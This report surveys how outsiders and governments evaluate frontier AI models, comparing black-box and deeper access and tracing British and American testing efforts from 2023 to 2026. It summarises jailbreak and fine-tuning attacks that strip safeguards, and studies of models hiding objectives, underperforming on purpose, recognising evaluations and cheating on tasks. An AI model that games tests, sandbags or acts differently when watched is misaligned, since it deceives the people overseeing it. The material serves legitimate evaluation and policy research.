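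OpenAI also withheld most details of how it had trained GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell how many test questions the model had already seen, or whether OpenAI had trained it on prompts like the ones they were using. Access to the weights would not have settled this, because weights contain no list of the training documents. But a health ministry did not need these details to find out whether ChatGPT gave bad medical advice.

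Most outsiders had no access before release. A test gives much the same result a week before launch as a week after, so this limit affected what people could do with a result more than the result itself. Outsiders began testing ChatGPT when it was already public, so nothing they found could have delayed the launch. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with early access may test something different from the product, because a developer may change a model a good deal in its last weeks before release.

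Finally, customers got GPT-4 only after OpenAI had trained it to refuse some requests. If it refused a question about weapons, they could not tell whether it could have answered. They could measure what ordinary users would get, but not reliably estimate what a thief with the weights could get. Jailbreaks helped somewhat. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one jailbreak got the March version of GPT-4 to answer 78% of the sensitive questions. Whether the model could have answered the other 22% remained unknown, and jailbroken answers may be worse than those from a model never trained to refuse.

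A tester could have some of these kinds of access without the others. The experts OpenAI invited used an early GPT-4 with few safeguards months before its release, but they sent text and read replies like everyone else. Researchers Meta approved for OPT had the weights and the training logbook, but OPT was a much weaker model than GPT-4.

### The argument that replies are not enough

The argument of Casper and colleagues has roughly these premises:

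1. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Such tests have often missed jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.
2. Results depend on the inputs the evaluator chose and can therefore mislead. A system may pass a simple test for discrimination although its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the fault.
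3. A reply does not show which part of the system produced it. A filter can hide what the model behind it would have written.
4. A model's explanation of its own answer is unreliable, because it often doesn't match how the model reached the answer.
5. Finding a fault from outside gives little help in fixing it. The developer can train the model on the bad example, but this may leave the cause in place.
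6. Access to the internals and to the developer's records allows methods that deal with these problems.
7. Developers can give that access without much risk of a leak.

They conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access.

The table condenses their list of techniques. The column for indirect white-box access covers evaluators who can run anything on the model but cannot copy it. A gradient measures how small changes to a model's input or weights would alter its output, so an attacker can use it to choose which changes to try.

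| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | Indirect white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks borrowed from another model, automated search using replies alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks on the model's internal activity | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
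| Interpreting the model's internal activity | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examining training data, methods and source code; choosing tests that complement the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Even full white-box access doesn't include anything in the second-to-last row. An auditor who had GPT-4's weights but no documents would still have had to guess what OpenAI had already tested.

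The premise about the number of inputs is true, but it matters much more for some evaluations than for others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the whole HELM study sent 17.4 million queries. This makes it hopeless to search for the worst thing a model will ever write, but it hardly matters for estimating an average. A ministry with 1,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations could have estimated how often the advice was wrong to within about three percentage points, however many other prompts were possible. But only OpenAI had the conversations, so the ministry would have needed some outside-the-box access to draw its sample.

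The claims about interpretation are the least secure, at least for 2023. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear, and so answers conservatives and liberals differently. From outside, she can only collect examples and look for a difference. With access to the internals, she could train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adapting to them. This would be stronger evidence than any number of harmless replies, but a better program might find what the first one missed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to apply the most thorough ones to large models.

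### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, agree that a model's replies are sometimes not enough. But they defend black-box access as the one kind every auditor should have, because it provides evidence about the actual system people will use.

Cen and Alur's main reason is that two developers could train on identical data and get models that differ in accuracy or fairness, because they made other choices differently or started from different random weights. An auditor who finds few women in a hiring tool's training data has reason to suspect that the tool treats women unfairly, but she has to test it on applications to find out. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. An engineer will learn more if she can also take the car apart, but she can't replace the crash test by studying the factory's plans.

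Black-box tests also have practical advantages. An auditor can run the same test on any model that takes the same kind of input, even after a developer changes the architecture. The test needs less expertise and reveals fewer trade secrets. New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on this approach. It requires auditors to calculate how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, which they can do from the tool's outputs without seeing how it works.

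Cen and Alur also write that people who make hiring decisions can behave better while an auditor is watching, whereas an AI system's test results are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That was a fair working assumption for 2022 models, but "guaranteed" is too strong now that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

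Cen and Alur's Facebook example shows what outside testing leaves out. Around 2017, the company's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but would have struggled to trace them to the weight given to emoji reactions.

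While lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, Google wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for source code, because a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and two very different models can run on nearly the same code. But it gives no reason to stop auditors from fine-tuning a model or reading its developer's test results. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for leaving GPT-4's size and training methods out of its technical report. Both were real concerns, but they are better reasons to withhold the details from the public than from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

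The security risks vary a good deal with the kind of access. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators might work out parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities. Someone with a version that never refuses could misuse it, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue that AI companies already run a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Supervising evaluators also takes up staff time.

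The security objection to letting evaluators fine-tune models was weak by August 2023. OpenAI was then selling fine-tuning of gpt-3.5-turbo to ordinary customers while keeping the weights on its own servers, so it could hardly have argued that offering the same service to a vetted government evaluator was too dangerous. The objection to handing over the weights is much stronger, because nobody can take back a copy.

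### Experiments on the size of the gap

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct test, a blind auditing game. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the scoring model used in its training, even by exploiting that model's mistakes. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team, which had only API access and no training data, did not.

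This result fits the argument for deeper access very well, but there were only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the API. The game also varied access to the weights and access to the training data at the same time. The training data included documents that the researchers had written about the scoring model's supposed mistakes in order to plant the aim, so a team that searched the data could find strong clues. The result can't show how well a team would have done with the weights alone, and a real developer's data might contain no such clues.

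Other experiments compare prompting with fine-tuning as ways to bring out an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good answers often restored the full ability without the password. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on models with hidden abilities. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task where the concealment was harder to remove. An evaluator limited to prompts would have missed the programming ability without knowing it.

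*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model against five kinds of attack through the input and six that altered the model itself. Fine-tuning could undo the best removal methods within 16 steps, or small updates to the weights. A model whose developer claimed to have removed its knowledge of how to make a weapon might therefore pass a test through an API, although anyone with the weights could quickly restore that knowledge. Casper is also the first author of the 2024 argument for deeper access, so this isn't entirely independent support for it, but other researchers can check the experiment because it used open models.

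### What carries back to the models of 2023

The best evidence about early 2023 comes from later tests of the same model families. After OpenAI allowed fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, was enough to break down the model's safeguards. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang et al., 2023) showed that GPT-4 gave harmful answers 95% of the time after fine-tuning on 340 examples.

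An API customer could have found that in June 2023, GPT-4 still refused 69% of the sensitive questions that Chen and colleagues sent with a jailbreak. From this, an official would have correctly concluded that the product had become harder to abuse, but could not have learned that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples would remove most of that resistance. This was irrelevant to the public at the time because customers could not fine-tune GPT-4, but it would have mattered a lot to a government deciding how well OpenAI should protect the weights from theft, or whether to set conditions for companies that sell fine-tuning.

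The experiments with hidden aims and passwords are harder to apply to 2023, because the researchers deliberately built in the concealment. They show what black-box tests can miss, but they are not evidence that GPT-4 was hiding anything. Barnes had argued that evaluators could rule out pretence in a model that reasoned too poorly to keep it up. A more ordinary problem was that nobody outside OpenAI had tried hard enough to bring out what GPT-4 could do. ARC, for example, had not been able to fine-tune it.

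Access to GPT-4's internals would also have been less useful in early 2023 than it would be today. Researchers could explain in detail how small networks did simple tasks, but they had no comparable method for frontier models. An auditor with the weights would have benefited mostly from being able to fine-tune the model and use its gradients to design attacks. A government would probably have learned more from a version without safety training and a description of the training data, both of which OpenAI withheld, than from the internals.

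### Open models as stand-ins

Outsiders without access to GPT-4's internals could examine those of similar open models. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the gradients of open models to find text that stopped those models from refusing. They then tried the text on closed models through their APIs. At least one of several attack texts got a harmful answer for about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2.

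So an open model could be a good place to look for weaknesses, as long as someone then checked them on the real target. Casper and colleagues count attacks found this way among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Much of the attack text looks like gibberish that a human red-teamer would be very unlikely to type. The low figure for Claude 2 may mean that Anthropic trained the model better, or that the model differed too much from the open ones for the attack to carry over, and an outsider could not easily tell which.

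Open models such as OPT and BLOOM were poor stand-ins for measuring the abilities of restricted models. The open models in HELM trailed the best restricted ones most on factual knowledge, so GPT-4 might still be able to explain a laboratory method that BLOOM could not. OPT and BLOOM also had not been trained to refuse requests, so they were useless for predicting how well a commercial chatbot's safeguards would hold up. They were most useful for developing test methods. A government laboratory could have learned to fine-tune and attack OPT in early 2023 and been ready to do the same with a stronger model if its developer ever allowed it.

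### Research interfaces

A developer can also let researchers run deeper tests while the weights stay on its own servers. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what access different kinds of research require. A study of bias may need only a fixed version of a model and some facts about its training, while a study of how the model represents a concept needs access to the model's internal activity. A developer can therefore match the access to the research, with options between a chat window and full release of the model.

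Casper and colleagues describe one way to do this. The developer gives auditors unrestricted access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors write and debug their tests on these, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real model. Another way is to invite auditors to a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely work with confidential records under professional rules and contracts.

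None of this was ready for use in 2023. Some outputs that look harmless can let someone reconstruct a model's weights, so a developer would need grounds to reject a request, and a neutral party would need to settle any dispute. According to Charnock and colleagues, secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where neither side can see the other's secrets, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

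The simplest improvement would have been for OpenAI to give a short list of evaluators GPT-4's log-probabilities, which would have been enough to make calibration tests possible. This needed no new technology, since OpenAI's older GPT-3 endpoint already returned log-probabilities.

### Three levels of access in 2026

By January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could describe outside evaluation before release as a regular part of developers' risk assessments. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three levels. The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means.

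| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text in and out before release; versions without training to refuse; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Standing instructions, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safety filters | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
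| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens | Also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also internal activity, gradients and the filters themselves | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Releases that depend on the test results |

Access to GPT-4 through the API in March 2023 fell well short of even AL1. Customers had no access before release, no version without safety training and very little information about the model. OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access to the original davinci, an older and less capable model, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning, which belong to AL2.

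The table also shows that "black-box" can cover a wide range of access. Charnock and colleagues still use the term for an evaluator who can switch off the filters and test a version that never refuses, because that evaluator sees only text. Such access is far better for judging the danger from misuse than what most people had in 2023. The labels are imprecise in other ways. The paper describes AL1 as involving "minimal" information, but the level includes details about safety filters that the paper elsewhere classes as "substantial". It also counts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues had put fine-tuning under white-box access. Casper is an author of both papers. A contract or a law would do better to name each permission than to rely on these labels.

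Developers were not yet meeting the standard. The code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators, Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely fix a broken test or design a new one. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2 safely. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the case for AL3 still relied on experiments with open models.

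### What unpublished documents revealed

In 2025 and 2026, the most informative new access was often to things other than weights. When METR tested GPT-5 before release, it could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an automated review of this reasoning with helping to show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught the model cheating on many tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Better access to GPT-4 in 2023 could not have provided the same reasoning record, because GPT-4 did not reason at length before answering unless prompted to.

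METR then moved from testing models to checking what developers wrote about them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, with no special access to the models, and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

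Much of what the report covers, such as how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company, can't be learned by testing a model through an API or even by examining its weights. But a review based on one document depends on what the company chose to write in it. Jurkovic and colleagues took on the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. They did not have the level of information the announcement described, and they expect different terms for future reviews.

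Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company cut nothing and that no conclusion changed. That is reassuring about this review, but readers have no way to know about reviews that companies vetoed.

In other reviews, the fuller record changed how reviewers judged the evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its model could not automate research. Using non-public material, the reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests. They would probably have disagreed if they had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

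The public version of the August 2026 report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence was accurate, but it left readers thinking that the company was further from its own warning threshold than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private report and much other unpublished data, concluded that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

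In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by giving a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR also discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. Its willingness to publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic is evidence that it is not too friendly to criticise the company. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement whenever it chose, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

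## What governments could have adopted, and what they did

In early 2023 governments knew far less about AI models than a bank supervisor knows about a bank. When Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, took charge of Britain's AI taskforce that June, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its department was a frontier AI researcher, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Any judgement about what governments neglected has to allow for how little expertise they had.

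### Four tests of a usable method

A department could have adopted an evaluation method in the spring of 2023 if it passed four tests:

1. Its inventors had published enough detail for others to repeat it.
2. It worked on models that the department could download or use as an ordinary customer, without special permission from the developer.
3. The department could afford the charges and find the staff.
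4. The result helped to answer a question that officials had to decide, such as whether staff could rely on ChatGPT when advising the public.

| Method | Public? | No special permission? | Affordable? | Answered a policy question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Yes | Yes, apart from the waitlist for GPT-4's API | Yes, about $13,300 in API charges for GPT-4, plus staff | Partly: reliability and fairness, but not danger |
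| BIG-bench | Yes | Yes, apart from the GPT-4 waitlist | Small selections, yes; the full set needed skilled engineers | Hardly, because GPT-4 had trained on parts of it |
| Red-teaming | Yes for crowdworkers and software; only in outline for experts | Mostly, though a developer could suspend testers' accounts | Yes | Yes: whether safeguards held |
| API probing | Yes | Yes, apart from the GPT-4 waitlist | Yes, often under $200 | Yes, if officials chose the questions |
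| Extreme-risk evaluations | Only in outline | For released models, yes; for fine-tuning GPT-4, no | Rarely, because they needed scarce specialists | In principle, but a model's failure proved little |

The waitlist is the main reason for doubt about the second test. OpenAI would probably have let a government skip it, but that would have been a favour from the company the government was evaluating. ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, had no waitlist.

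### What a team could have reported by June

If a department had assigned five people to evaluate the models when GPT-4 came out in mid-March and wanted a report by mid-June, the best place to start would have been an API test with its own questions. A tax office could have taken 1,000 real enquiries, removed the names and sent them to gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for about $22. Most of the work would have been marking the 2,000 replies. If two people marked every reply, each spending six minutes on it, marking would have taken 400 hours, or two weeks for the whole team. The office could then have reported how often each model gave wrong tax advice, to within about three percentage points. It could not have explained the mistakes or promised that the figures would hold after OpenAI's next update.

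HELM would have let the team compare the new models with 30 older ones. For about $14,000 in API charges, the team could have reported whether the two OpenAI models became less accurate when users made typos or wrote in African American English, which an office that serves the whole public needs to know. But the team could not have measured GPT-4's calibration, so it couldn't have told staff when to trust the model's confidence. The results also would not have shown a security minister whether either model could help someone make a weapon.

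BIG-bench would have been the least useful of the five. The team could have reported that GPT-4 beat gpt-3.5-turbo on hard reasoning questions, but could not have told how much of the lead came from memorised answers. The best reason for a government to run BIG-bench was to predict what the next model would do, and the team could not have done that either.

The doctors, chemists and police officers the government already employed were well suited to red-teaming because they knew which replies would be dangerous in their own fields. In three months, a few dozen of them could have produced a dated list of harmful replies and found out which published jailbreaks still worked. They would have had to repeat the attacks just before publishing, because the jailbreak that Chen and colleagues tried worked far less often on GPT-4's June version than on its March version. They could not have determined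 how often ordinary users saw such replies, and they would have needed a control group to find out whether the replies were more useful than a search engine.

On extreme risks, the team could have built its own version of ARC's program for running GPT-4 as an agent and described where the model got stuck. A report in June would have contained little, because even ARC's evaluators, who had a head start and help from the developers, had not yet published their results on 12 tasks. Without fine-tuning the model, the team also could not have ruled out that someone who stole the weights could get much more from it. The team might have done better to have government scientists write secret biology and chemistry questions for testing later models.

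### What governments were being urged to do

Governments had received similar advice well before ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments themselves measure AI systems' abilities and effects. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They suggested starting with small pilots, such as competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems and a national record of harm caused by AI. Governments would set the aims and keep the core data, but could pay universities or companies to do some of the work.

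The proposal, made two years before GPT-4, did not require developers' cooperation or permission. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark explain that governments would examine commercially available systems with no more access than a standard customer could expect. But most of the examples concerned computer vision, robotics and research trends, so a government that had followed the advice would have entered 2023 with trained staff but few suitable tests for chatbots.

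Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored them, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, products would surprise officials, and lawmakers would rush. They expected private money to then pay for measurement that served commercial interests, and this was partly right. By March 2023 OpenAI was running its own public testing software and choosing the experts who examined GPT-4, and HELM depended on API credits from companies whose models it tested.

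Anthropic, where Jack Clark worked, made a narrower proposal in April 2023. Its *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) asked Congress to give NIST, the American standards agency, $15 million above its 2023 funding and 22 more posts for AI work, which would have doubled its AI staff. NIST had asked for about half as many posts and $5 million. Anthropic wanted the agency to catalogue existing tests, check whether they were scientifically valid and build a voluntary testbed where developers could look for risks before release. Anthropic's blog post *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) called the idea "shovel ready" in comparison with proposals for new regulators or a pause in AI development.

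The memo's first example of rapid progress unintentionally illustrates the need for such work. Anthropic wrote that AI systems had scored in the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the OpenAI figure for which Martínez later could not find a proper source. No public body had checked this figure when Anthropic used it in a request for public money to measure AI.

In June, Anthropic gave a less optimistic account of the field to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American agency that had asked for views on holding AI companies accountable. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* warns that many people outside the laboratories overestimated how mature evaluation was and wrongly assumed that precise tests existed for whatever policymakers cared about. It cites BBQ, the bias test, which took eight people six months and about two and a half person-years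 of work to build.

Anthropic recommended more public funding, disclosure of developers' test methods and results, and compulsory red-teaming by outsiders before release once good testers were available. It also wanted governments to base rules on a model's abilities instead of its size. Good tests of ability did not exist, so as a rough interim measure it suggested reviewing any model whose training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

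The comment and the 2021 proposal also differ on access. Anthropic wrote that an average customer's API access was not enough to audit highly capable models, because auditors needed to fine-tune them. The two positions are compatible if their aims differ, since a customer's access is enough to test how a product responds to the public but not to find the limits of what a model can do.

Anthropic's claim that skilled red-teamers worked almost exclusively at AI companies deserves more suspicion, because it implied that auditors needed the help of the companies they were auditing. Academics and students outside these companies had already found many failures in ChatGPT and GPT-4. The claim is more plausible for the harder task of getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic had worked closely with ARC since November 2022 and found that ARC's auditors still depended heavily on Anthropic's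 staff.

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposed that auditors examine how a company manages its work, the model itself before release, and the products built on it. A government could have begun auditing products immediately with an ordinary API account. The other two kinds of audit required either the developer's consent or a law.

### Face recognition as a precedent

Anthropic modeled the testbed on NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which developers give NIST their software and the agency runs it on photographs the developers have not seen. Whittlestone and Clark describe how NIST examined more than a hundred systems in 2019. It found significant differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups, and published 1,200 pages of further technical analysis.

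The precedent shows that a public agency can repeatedly test a fast-moving commercial technology without regulating it. Its work can also help other outsiders. The 2018 academic study *Gender Shades* built on NIST's data and methods, and found that commercial vision systems worked unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM, one of the companies studied, updated its system in response.

The comparison is weaker for language models. NIST can count face-recognition errors because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but a request for medical or legal advice may have many acceptable answers, and someone has to judge each reply. NIST also runs the face-recognition software itself, so its photographs stay secret and the version under test doesn't change. OpenAI was not going to hand over GPT-4's weights, so NIST would have had to send its questions to the company's servers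 and trust that the model behind the API stayed the same.

Developers also have different incentives in the two kinds of test. They want a high score in face recognition because it helps them sell the software. In a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, a high score hurts the developer, so a developer that volunteers has little reason to help the tester raise it. A low score may therefore mean that the model is harmless or that nobody tried hard enough to get a higher one.

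NIST could therefore have reused its old method to test accuracy and fairness. It could have written a private set of questions about taxes, health and benefits, run them on every major chatbot each quarter and published the rankings. It could not have used this method to test for self-replication or biological weapons capabilities.

### What Britain did

Britain announced its taskforce in March 2023 and promised it £100 million on 24 April, about eight times the increase Anthropic wanted for NIST. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* describes spending on AI infrastructure and public services to build national capability and get safe AI into wide use. It compares the body to the country's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. Ministers promised to make safety and reliability a priority, but testing was not the taskforce's main purpose initially,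 and the first planned projects were pilots in public services.

By 12 June the emphasis had changed, and Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, presented the £100 million as money for safety research. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The promise was loose enough that a company could keep it by offering priority access to a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

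| Date | Research staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One researcher with three years' experience of frontier AI | Companies promise "early or priority access" |
| September 2023 | A team with 50 years' combined experience | Taskforce reports a commitment to "deep model access" |
| October 2023 | 150 years' combined experience | Taskforce is still working to secure the access |
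| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | Testing before release has begun |
| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers | First results published, on models already public |

Hiring went faster than the negotiations over access. Twenty weeks after Sunak's speech, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report that it had been working with the companies since June to secure access. At Britain's summit in November, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). The government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

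The taskforce planned to use existing methods, namely model evaluations, red-teaming and, once it had the access, fine-tuning and study of models' internals. It hired people who already did such work. ARC Evals was to assess risks just beyond the abilities of current models. The security company Trail of Bits worked on cyberattack risks under Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of Codex at OpenAI. RAND was another partner, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, was to help develop tests of social effects. In October, Rumman Chowdhury joined from the team behind the DEF CON event.

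This was a sensible way to make up for lost time, but it left the government reliant on a small group of experts. Paul Christiano, the co-founder of ARC, sat on the taskforce's advisory board while ARC's evaluation team was one of the taskforce's partners. The board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. Whittlestone and Clark had warned that a measurement body could easily fail to connect with the officials who make decisions. The taskforce faced little risk of this because it reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

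### The first official results

The UK AI Security Institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five models, labelled Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, that the public could already use.

For chemistry and biology, experts wrote more than 600 private questions. Experts with a PhD or relevant work experience answered some of them, with web search and up to an hour for each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts who answered. A second model did most of the marking. It passed fewer than 1% of the answers that human markers had called wrong, but it was less reliable at identifying partly right answers. Its agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans.

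The cybersecurity tests were puzzles in which the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles for high-school students but made little progress on 12 for university students. The institute wrote ten more puzzles and kept them private. Models did about as well on these, so memorised solutions probably did not explain the results. As agents, two models completed 20% to 40% of the tasks that would take a software engineer less than an hour. No model finished any of the long tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours.

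The attacks on safeguards were the simplest part of the exercise. The institute's staff put each harmful question into a prepared prompt, or followed a short recipe to write a prompt for it, and sent the result as an ordinary API request. With five attempts, all four models attacked answered almost every question. The staff then tried the attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy, so the answers to the harmful questions may also have been correct.

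A department could have run much of this exercise on GPT-4 a year earlier. None of it required the model's weights, and the attacks required only a customer's access. But some of the public test sets did not exist in March 2023, including GAIA, from which the institute took short agent tasks, and HarmBench, which supplied harmful questions. Building new tests would also have held the department back, since the UK AI Security Institute says it spent thousands of hours building its own.

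The institute would not name the companies or models it had tested, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported, so the public could do little with the results. A hospital, for example, could not have used them to choose a chatbot. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings on that developer's model. By then it had also tested one frontier model before release, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, but had not yet published the results.

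### Methods still in use

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models. Forerunners of all the institute's main methods were available or under development in early 2023.

| Early-2023 method | Official British use since |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of questions | Private sets in chemistry and biology, each with over 280 open-ended questions |
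| Expert red-teaming | Specialists write new jailbreaks and have found weaknesses in every system tested |
| Language models run as agents | Simulated cyberattacks and simplified self-replication tasks |
| Comparing chatbots with search engines | Uplift studies with a control group |
| Alignment evaluation | Tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research |

The uplift studies fill the gap that the MIT exercise left. In one, people without scientific training wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. The study measured written plans, so it doesn't show that the participants could have done the laboratory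 work.

The UK AI Security Institute was still using these methods in the spring of 2026, when it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. It also published an evaluation of whether models would sabotage safety research, a kind of test that barely existed in 2023.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is responsible for official testing. When it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in 2025, it used benchmarks and jailbreaks, both of which outsiders were using in early 2023. NIST has also recommended red-teaming competitions.

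### Neglected or immature?

People who think governments neglected usable methods can cite the safeguard results. In May 2024, the institute publicly reported that basic attacks had worked on every model it tried them on. Chen and colleagues had found much the same for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, using 100 questions and one jailbreak. An official version of this test would have cost very little and carried more weight with ministers than an academic paper.

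Governments also lost the chance to watch the trend from its start. The institute later found that models from 2022 scored about 40% below human experts on its biology questions, and that models overtook the experts in early 2024. A department that had written such questions in the spring of 2023 would probably have found the models unimpressive at first, but by repeating the test every few months, it could have seen newer models close the gap.

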